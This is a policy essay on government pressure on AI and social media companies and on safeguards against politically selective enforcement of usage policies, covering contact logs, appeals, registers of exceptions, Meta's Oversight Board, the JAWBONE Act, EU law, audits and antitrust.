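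A company can easily log its contacts with government officials, but legislators can subpoena the log, as House Republicans did with Facebook's emails, so employees may leave out the most sensitive contacts. An auditor could catch some omissions by comparing the log with executives' calendars.

### Notice and appeal

A useful notice would tell a banned user which rule and what conduct led to the ban, whether a person or software made the decision, and whether a government had requested it. A user who doesn't know about such a request can't sue the official who made it. Any appeal would go to someone who took no part in the ban.

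The Oversight Board set out similar principles in June 2026, when it reviewed an account ban for the first time. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after it posted images with a bullseye over a female journalist's face. *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* agreed with the ban but criticised the process. Meta was slow to review the threats and acted after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Her complaint was justified, but a journalist without contacts there might have waited longer. The Board received more than 750 comments, and many users told it that they had been unable to appeal or had never received an explanation, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

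Companies can improve their notices. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), notification rates for posts removed after formal government reports rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram in a year, following the Board's advice. These figures exclude informal requests.

A large provider can also afford human review of appeals. If each of the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 took ten minutes, reviewing them would occupy about 75 people full time. Ten minutes is a guess, and complicated cases would take much longer. Detailed notices would help some offenders avoid detection, so a company might reasonably give less detail to a suspected foreign intelligence service.

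### A register that an outsider can read

Customers whom the company wrongly spared from enforcement don't appeal, so an outside reviewer needs a register of exceptions to find them. The register would include refused and withdrawn requests, and would record the reasons and the names of the approvers. The reviewer could compare similar requests from customers on different political sides and publish the findings without identifying anyone.

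Meta has moved slowly towards something similar. It sometimes makes a "spirit of the policy" allowance for content that breaks the letter of a rule but not its purpose. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish a list of every such allowance it had applied at scale in the previous three years, with reasons. At the end of 2025, Meta was "still considering ways" to publish details. The precedents that OpenAI plans to share with its staff may already contain much of what a register would.

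A company can get around a register of exceptions by granting favours that it doesn't call exceptions. If a manager raises a detection threshold for one customer or tells enforcement staff to leave an account alone, nobody records it in the register. Whoever reviews the register would also need access to account settings.

### Protecting staff who object

Employees can see favours that never appear in a register, but reporting them is risky. Facebook fired the engineer who collected examples of erased strikes, though it denied that his research was the reason. A formal channel would let an employee send a complaint to someone outside the usual chain of command, such as a board committee or the outside reviewer. Its rules would set a deadline for a written answer and forbid retaliation.

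The US State Department has had a dissent channel since 1971. In January 2017, about 1,000 diplomats used it to oppose Trump's restrictions on travel from seven mostly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go. Such a channel can preserve a record of objections, but leaders can still ignore them.

Employees have political views too, and one who dislikes ICE could use the complaint channel to demand that the company cancel the agency's contract, regardless of what the usage policy permits. Whoever receives complaints should therefore ask for a comparable case that the company treated differently, and dismiss complaints that are only about who the customer is.

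### What Meta's Oversight Board could and couldn't do

Meta's Oversight Board is the main test of outside review funded by the company being reviewed. It began work in 2020 and has 20 members from different countries and professions. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but only has to respond to its policy recommendations.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the Board has received more than $280 million and issued over 200 binding rulings. That is about $1.4 million per ruling, although the money also paid for policy work and Meta may not have meant the Board to be cheap. Meta has reported 100 million enforcement attempts a day, and the Board issues about 40 rulings a year, so it can review only a sample of Meta's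 decisions.

Most of the Board's influence therefore depends on its recommendations. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and states that 74% are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* presents a similar figure, about 75%, as the share Meta implemented, which overstates the Board's success. Meta's appendix for the second half of 2025 lists 89 entries. Meta classed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term, and planned no further updates on the other two. It had only partly carried out some of the 21, such as the one on health misinformation.

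Even so, the Oversight Board obtained information about cross-check that Meta had not volunteered, and Meta changed some of its practices as a result. No outside body has obtained comparable disclosures and changes from an AI company.

The Board had little power over Meta's new rules of January 2025. Meta ended fact-checking in the United States, and users cannot appeal against the end of a programme. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, told Engadget that fact-checking was hard to address through the Board's ordinary cases. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies* explains that the Board could write an advisory opinion only if Meta asked for one.

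In April the Oversight Board decided 11 cases and made 17 recommendations based on them, including one for a human rights assessment of Meta's rule changes (*Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*). The new rules had not affected the outcome of any of the cases. In *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), its reply to one group of four recommendations, Meta promised only to assess whether each was feasible. That November, months after Meta had stopped using American fact-checkers, the Board accepted Meta's request for advice on extending Community Notes, its replacement for fact-checking, to other countries.

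A reviewer may also move toward the company's position. Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the Board became more tolerant of harmful speech after the changes. The argument is based on a few decisions, and the Board had often defended controversial political posts before 2025, so the shift may be small.

Funding is a more obvious weakness. According to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, sent it fewer cases, and told members that it might stop paying after 2028. Meta has since promised funding through 2028, which MediaPost, citing Reuters, puts at $13 million, less than half of the $30 million annual minimum Meta promised in 2024. The Board also wants to review AI companies' decisions, but that would require changes to its legal documents, and Meta has not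 moved forward with them.

In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) publicly criticised two mistakes made close to elections. Meta had removed an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement opposed to Trump, and had restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's left-wing president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, under its fraud rules. The co-chairs asked why cross-check had not protected the No Kings account. Both errors hurt the left, but two cases are too few to show a pattern, and the Board called them enforcement failures without alleging a political motive. It also pointed out that Meta publishes no figures that would let outsiders judge how well its election work performs.

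An AI company that wanted a stronger reviewer could pay the reviewer's costs several years in advance, let it choose its own cases and examine rule changes without an invitation, and give it access to the exceptions register.

### Governance bodies at AI companies

Neither Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust nor OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is known to have reviewed a ban or an exception under a usage policy, though both might seem suited to it. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. OpenAI's committee oversees the safety of major model releases and can delay one. The two bodies' published roles, however, concern the company's direction and the dangers of its models.

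In the Pentagon dispute, Amodei himself conducted the negotiations and announced Anthropic's refusal. The trust could in principle influence such a decision by changing the board, but this would be a very slow way to settle a contract dispute. The clause in Anthropic's policy that allows separate terms for governments doesn't identify who at the company decides on them.

Both bodies could receive a quarterly summary of exceptions and hear staff complaints. The trustees would be especially suited to this because they don't profit from government sales. But the trust exists to protect the company's mission, not to balance the political parties. If trustees and executives shared the same political blind spot, they wouldn't notice it in the summary.

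### A police force and an activist group ask for the same help

Suppose a police force and an immigrant-rights group each buy phone-location records from the same data broker. The police ask an AI model to work out where 30 named protest organisers sleep, work and meet, and the group asks the same about 30 named ICE agents. Neither has a court order or the consent of the people it wants to track. Both requests violate a rule like Anthropic's, so a provider with such a rule should refuse both and give both customers the same warning.

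Then an aide to the governor calls the provider's head of government affairs. The aide wants the police request approved and the activists' account closed. Without safeguards, the police might get a "public safety" exception by the evening, and the group might be banned for "harassment".

| Safeguard | What it would catch | What could still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | Staff can't call one request an investigation and the other stalking | A new definition that exempts police |
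| Separate staff | The head of government affairs can't pass the demand to reviewers | A call to the chief executive |
| Hidden names | Reviewers see two nearly identical requests | Details that reveal who is asking |
| Two approvals | The form has no court order to cite | Two approvers who both want the police contract |
| Contact log | The aide's call appears just before the decisions | An unrecorded call |
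| Notice and appeal | The group learns that an official asked for its ban | The favour to the police |
| Exceptions register | An outside reviewer finds the police exception beside the group's ban | Harm done before the review |
| Dissent channel | A reviewer whose manager overruled her can report it | A reviewer who fears for her job |

The safeguards work best together. The group can get its ban overturned on appeal, but the appeal can't reveal the exception, which the register can reveal only after the police have used it. A call to the chief executive would bypass the separation of staff, but the chief executive would still need somebody to sign the form.

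If the police return with a warrant to track one suspect in an arson case, their request is no longer like the activists', because a judge has examined the evidence against one person. The provider could grant the police an exception and still refuse the activists, who may complain of bias. Their complaint would be justified if the provider had refused police with a similar warrant in a state governed by the other party, which a reviewer could check in the register.

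Both customers could also ask for help with something the rule permits. The police could ask to estimate the size of a crowd from anonymised records, and the group could ask to map the districts where ICE makes the most arrests. If the provider helps with only one of these requests, it is applying the rule unevenly, and a warrant would not account for the difference.

### The case against rigid rules

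People who enforce these policies can object that fixed definitions and extra approvals make enforcement worse. Misuse changes faster than committees can meet, and offenders who can read a precise rule can stay just outside its scope. A slogan may be a threat in one country and a joke in another, and a reviewer who can't see the customer's identity may misjudge it. The Oversight Board itself blames some of Meta's wrongful removals on automated tools that ignore political context, and it wants a "more detailed but still flexible framework" for account bans.

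The objection is strong against definitions and hidden names, but weaker against the other safeguards. Logs, written reasons and second approvals leave staff free to use their judgement and make it possible to compare those judgements. In an emergency, one employee could block an account at once and a colleague could review the decision within two days. A company rarely needs to grant an exception that quickly, though a hospital under cyberattack might need one.

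Companies can also keep their rules up to date with misuse by revising them often. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company rewrites its policy every year, and that the latest version draws on influence operations and surveillance it had observed. The old policy already banned networks of fake accounts, but it spread the relevant rules across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. A company can therefore apply a general ban to a new kind of deception and write the detailed rule later, provided it records how it handles cases in the meantime.

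Even under well-designed procedures, staff who must justify every unusual decision will make fewer of them, and some deserving customers will wait or give up. Whether the procedures are worthwhile depends on how often officials interfere, which outsiders can't measure yet.

When a company revises its policy often, its leaders can also get around every other safeguard by changing the rule for everyone, as Meta did in 2025. They then don't need to grant an exception or overrule a reviewer. A notice period helps a little. Anthropic published its 2026 policy five weeks before it took effect, which gave customers and critics time to compare the versions and ask who wanted the changes.

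## Safeguards that come from outside the company

When a provider refuses an official, it faces the consequences alone, and a competitor may take the work. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause in February 2026, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. The people Anthropic's surveillance limit would have protected got, at most, the looser limit in OpenAI's contract. An executive who expects this may conclude that refusing would lose her company a customer and protect nobody, and an approval form or contact log won't change her mind.

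Outside rules can change that calculation because they bind every provider or the officials themselves. But most also give some official a new power over AI companies that the official can use to pressure them.

### Bills against jawboning

The JAWBONE Act would restrain the whole federal executive, whereas the consent decree of 2026 restrains three agencies for the benefit of a few plaintiffs. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* lists supporters from the American Civil Liberties Union to Americans for Tax Reform. Three Democrats joined the Republicans when the committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 10 on 16 September, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict 'jawboning' advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). No full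 Senate vote has been reported since.

As originally written, the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) would bar federal agencies and employees from coercing a broadcaster, an online platform or an AI provider into changing the lawful expression it carries or generates. Coercion includes taking an unfavourable action, threatening one, or implying that one is possible. Judges would weigh eight factors, some of which, such as tone and authority, repeat the questions from *Vullo*. They would also consider whether the official contacted the company privately, whether the official said the message had no legal force, and whether the company ended up acting against its own policies. This last question is close to asking whether the company enforced its policies selectively.

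Anyone harmed could sue for damages and legal costs. Because damages compensate for past injuries, the right to sue for them would help people like Jill Hines, who failed in Murthy v. Missouri to show that future restrictions were likely. If the government asked a judge to dismiss the case, the judge could first give the plaintiff 30 days to gather evidence, and then 30 more.

Cruz said the bill would give standing to people who believe officials harmed their speech, but Congress can't grant standing by itself. The Constitution requires a real injury, and the Supreme Court held in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) that a statutory violation does not automatically count as one. In *The JAWBONE Act*, Calvert (2026) considers it important that plaintiffs could win even if the attempted coercion changed nothing. But a user whose account survived would struggle to show that she had been injured. The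 company that received the threat would have a stronger claim but be much less willing to sue its regulator.

The bill protects AI users less fully than social media users. For platforms, it covers coercion meant to change a moderation policy. For AI systems, it mentions only changes to what the system generates and limits on a person's use of it. The bill might therefore not cover an official who coerced OpenAI into rewriting its usage policy, unless a judge also treated ChatGPT as an online platform. It probably doesn't cover demands for favours either, since an official who wants a provider to spare an ally's account isn't asking it to limit anyone's use.

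The bill would still let agencies give directions about their own official use of a model. Under that exemption, the Pentagon could have demanded its clause from Anthropic, though the exemption would not obviously cover the punishment that followed. The bill doesn't apply to state officials such as Maria Vullo in New York or Andrew Bailey in Missouri.

The bill would also require the government to keep a public log of its contacts with companies. At least every 120 days, agencies would report what they had said to companies about expression on their services. The White House science office would publish a searchable summary identifying each request to change content, including implied requests. Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, would check the reporting every two years. The log would leave out classified messages and contacts that fall under the law-enforcement exemption.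 The president would control the office that publishes the log, even when the president's own staff had applied the pressure, but senior members of both parties on two congressional committees would see the full record at least once a year.

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that federal law sets no standards for AI, so officials who warn providers about dangerous outputs often have no statute to cite. She said an Energy Department employee could be sued for asking a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. Her amendment to remove AI providers from the log failed 15 to 13, though Cruz promised to work with her on how the bill treats AI.

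Cantwell probably overstated the danger, because the bill forbids coercion, not requests. But it counts implied threats as coercion, and the law professor Volokh (2025), who represented the National Rifle Association in Vullo, told the committee why a polite request can sound like a threat. He compared regulated companies to employees who, when their employer talks about unions, notice hints that a disinterested listener would miss. The committee made Cantwell's problem slightly worse by limiting the exemption for investigations to those under federal law, even though most American AI statutes are state laws.

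Senator Eric Schmitt, who filed the Murthy lawsuit as Missouri's attorney general, wants to penalise the companies as well. His bill would remove Section 230 immunity from a platform that made content decisions because of government communications, except for legitimate law enforcement or national security purposes. Cruz agreed to take it up at the committee's next session. The threat of losing immunity would give a platform a reason to refuse officials, even when a health agency accurately warns about a fake cure. The bill might not affect AI providers, since Section 230 may not cover what their chatbots write.

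### Limits that Congress sets on its own agencies

If a statute forbade bulk tracking of Americans with AI, an "any lawful use" clause would exclude such tracking. Every supplier would work under the same limit, set by elected legislators rather than a company, and no executive would have to refuse such a request.

Congress is considering such limits in the defence policy bill for 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would require that human operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, that the Pentagon keep records of how systems chose targets, and that AI never make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It otherwise largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House passed a sparer version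 in July, by 216 votes to 212. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to include firm limits in the final bill. Congress finished the previous year's bill in mid-December.

A statute would be harder to undo than the Pentagon's own rules. A Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over weapons, but in June Trump ordered the department to rewrite it. Enforcement is the weak point, because the Senate text assigns the checking of these weapons to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

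The Senate committee chose less specific wording on surveillance than several Democrats had proposed. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill of March 2026 would have stopped the Pentagon from using AI to monitor people in the United States without an individual legal basis, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). Representative Valerie Foushee's amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have barred funding for AI surveillance that a police officer would need a warrant to conduct.

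These two wordings could lead to opposite results in Amodei's example of ten million purchased phone records. Agencies have long maintained that they don't need a warrant for data they can buy, so Foushee's wording might permit the analysis. Slotkin's probably wouldn't, since no agency has a separate reason to suspect each of ten million people. The House voted in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying such data without a warrant, but the Senate never passed that bill.

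A defence bill also does not cover most of the agencies that pressed Anthropic in 2025. Even Slotkin's wording would not have applied to the FBI, ICE or a city police force, so contracts and usage policies would still govern what those customers may do.

Legislators also worry that companies could veto government uses of their products. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a provision that reserves certain functions for federal employees and the armed forces, apparently in response to companies that wanted to own a missile defence system and license it to the Pentagon. Critics of that arrangement feared that contractors could arbitrarily shut off or restrict the system. Congress can therefore limit both what the military does with a product and what the supplier may withhold.

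### Rights to reasons and appeals in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users rights that American users lack. A service that stores users' content must explain why when it removes that content or closes an account. Online platforms, other than small ones, must also give users at least six months to appeal for free and let them take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The law also requires companies to apply their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate" way, which is close to a ban on selective enforcement.

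These rights apply only partly to chatbots, because lawmakers wrote them for services that store and publish what users post. A provider probably has to give reasons for closing a chatbot account, since it stores the user's conversations. The rights to an appeal and to settlement by an outside body apply to services that spread content to the public, so they might cover a custom chatbot that a user has published, but probably not a ban over a private conversation. The provider does not have to explain a refusal by the model, because a refusal removes nothing that the user stored.

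The EU's AI Act offers little protection against selective enforcement. It requires providers of general-purpose models to include their acceptable use policies in the technical documents that regulators can request, but it doesn't require them to include records of how staff apply those policies.

Even full coverage would miss the users whom a provider spared at a minister's request, because they have nothing to appeal.

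### Audits and whistleblowers

Auditors can look for lenient enforcement that nobody appeals against. In July 2026 Illinois enacted the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers, every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Those audits will probably not cover politically selective enforcement of usage policies. The Illinois law resembles California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which deals with catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An auditor checking a developer's precautions against biological weapons has reason to test the classifiers for that subject, but not to examine why one party's consultant kept his account.

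A legislature could extend such a law without adding much work, because the auditor would already have access to the company. The audit would also need to cover the register of exceptions, a sample of closed and spared accounts, and any log of contacts with officials.

An auditor whom the company hires may want to keep the client, and one whom a governor picks may want to please the governor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy at industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants ordinarily hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. The researchers instead assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. Political favouritism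 is harder to measure than emissions, but random assignment would also stop an official from choosing a friendly auditor.

Employees may know about favours that an auditor's sample misses, but whistleblower law protects few who report them. SB 53 covers staff who assess safety risks and report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Broader laws usually protect people who report lawbreaking, and a company generally breaks no law by exempting a senator's ally from its own rules. An engineer like the one at Facebook who collected the erased strikes would therefore have little protection.

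The JAWBONE Act might help such employees indirectly. If it made an official's coercion illegal, an employee who reported the coercion would be reporting a violation of law. The bill would also let a provider's employees file complaints through the public website, but it would protect them from retaliation by the government, not by their employer.

### Joint commitments and the antitrust problem

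Providers could agree to refuse together so that none of them faces the consequences alone. If every leading provider had declined to support mass surveillance, the Pentagon could not have replaced Anthropic with a less restrictive competitor. But such an agreement would also have greatly strengthened the objection to private vetoes, because a few unelected executives would have denied the government an option that the law allowed.

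An agreement among AI providers to refuse surveillance work would probably be illegal. Antitrust law treats a joint refusal by competitors far more harshly than a refusal by one company, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that this was unlawful price-fixing, although many people thought the fees were too low for a proper defence. A court might judge AI providers more leniently because they would not be asking for money, but their lawyers would be unlikely to advise taking that risk.

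The companies have already been sued over something much looser. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. The defendants may well win, since supporting the same policy in public is not the same as making a deal, but even parallel statements can expose companies to the expense of a lawsuit.

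Such suits can also end a joint effort before a court rules. Large advertisers worked through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media to set common standards for which online content they would avoid funding. Republicans accused it of depriving conservative outlets of money. X sued in August 2024, and the alliance's parent body shut it down within days, saying the allegations had drained its resources.

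Joint commitments to openness are safer under antitrust law than agreed limits on enforcement, because each company still makes its own decision about every customer. Providers could jointly promise to publish officials' requests and to tell users when a request had led to a ban. Officials could then no longer single out one company for publishing. Earlier pledges give little reason to expect companies to keep such a promise without a penalty for breaking it. Twenty technology companies agreed in Munich in February 2024 to work against deceptive AI content in elections, but the accord was voluntary and set no sanctions. American antitrust law also protects competitors who lobby together for a law, so providers could jointly ask Congress to set limits that might be legally risky to agree on among themselves.

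### How a regulator can become a lever

A government that can license, block or audit AI models might prevent a disaster, but officials can also use that power to make unrelated demands. An example from American broadcasting shows that officials can threaten far more than the law lets them do. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses television stations, objected to a remark by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel's show the same day and brought it back within a week. Volokh thinks the commission might at most have imposed a modest fine or an admonition for the remark, and finds no precedent in four decades for more than a token punishment.

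A similar episode occurred in Europe in August 2024. Hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner responsible for the Digital Services Act, wrote to remind Musk of X's legal duties, while the Commission was already investigating the company. The Commission said Breton had acted without its approval, and he resigned the next month after a wider dispute.

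AI rules would give officials similar leverage. Senator Blackburn's office has published an AI bill that would create a federal evaluation programme for advanced systems, make participation mandatory, and impose penalties. Blackburn also told Google to shut down its models over Gemma's false stories. Her bill may be a reasonable safety measure, but an administration that shared her view of Google could use an evaluation to delay Gemini. The Biden officials who wanted Facebook to remove vaccine jokes would have had more influence if Facebook had needed their approval to release a model.

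The designs differ in how much an official could threaten without having to justify it.

| Design | Who chooses the decision-maker | Must it go to court first? | What becomes public | What an official could threaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | The president | No | Formal decisions, but not calls or delays | To delay or refuse a model |
| Power to block a model by court order | The president chooses the agency, and a judge decides | Yes | The agency's evidence, except secret parts | A lawsuit that the agency has to win |
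| Audit with no power to block | A random draw from accredited auditors | No | The auditor's report | To exclude auditors from the pool |

Licensing offers the most safety but also gives the government the most leverage over providers. An agency that can withhold approval never has to prove its case, and a provider can lose its lead over competitors during a three-month delay. Fixed terms and seats for both parties protect a regulator from political pressure only if the president respects them. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a 1914 statute allows removal only for specific causes such as neglect of duty.

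Requiring a court order removes most of this leverage, because the agency has to show a judge why a model is dangerous, and an insult to the president would not qualify. But a judge may need weeks to understand the technical evidence, and once a company has published a model's weights, no order can recall them. Legislators could let an agency block a release for a short period, such as 14 days, after which it would have to convince a judge. They could also limit this power to listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so that an agency could not delay a release over a model's political content.

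Publishing every contact between the regulator and a provider would help under any of these designs. Officials could still hint, but hinting would be riskier for them if the published record also showed when the provider's licence stalled. The JAWBONE Act's exemption for lawful investigations would probably keep many such contacts out of the Act's log, so an AI regulator would need its own publication rule.

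### Mandates for viewpoint neutrality

Some politicians would go further and require neutrality from the companies themselves. The case for this is that campaigns, newspapers and law firms increasingly depend on models from a few companies. A telephone company is not allowed to disconnect a party's office because it dislikes the party, and a provider of AI models could work under the same rule. It could still ban fake personas, as long as it banned them for everyone. An executive could also refuse an official's request to close a rival's account on the grounds that closing it would be illegal.

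If the law covered a model's answers, the official enforcing it would decide what neutral means, and companies would adjust their models to that official's opinions. Bailey thought a chatbot was deceptive if it ranked Trump last on antisemitism, while other people would call a chatbot biased for ranking him first. Moody v. NetChoice, which bars states from rebalancing private expression, may also block such a law.

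A narrower mandate could cover who gets an account and who loses it, but not the model's answers. Washington, D.C., already forbids businesses that serve the public to discriminate by political affiliation. In 2020, after a conservative group sued Google, Facebook, Twitter and Apple, a federal appeals court held that the rule covers only physical places. Under a version that covered online services, a banned consultant could win by proving that the company had spared a rival who did the same thing. A judge would see both files before deciding whether the cases were alike, which is better than leaving the question to an official who favors one side.

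The problem with letting banned users sue is the number of possible claims. If one in 10,000 of the users Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 had sued and alleged political bias, the company would have faced 1,140 lawsuits. A legislature could require each plaintiff to name a comparable account that the company had spared. That would stop most weak suits, but it would also stop most good ones, because banned users can't see other people's accounts.
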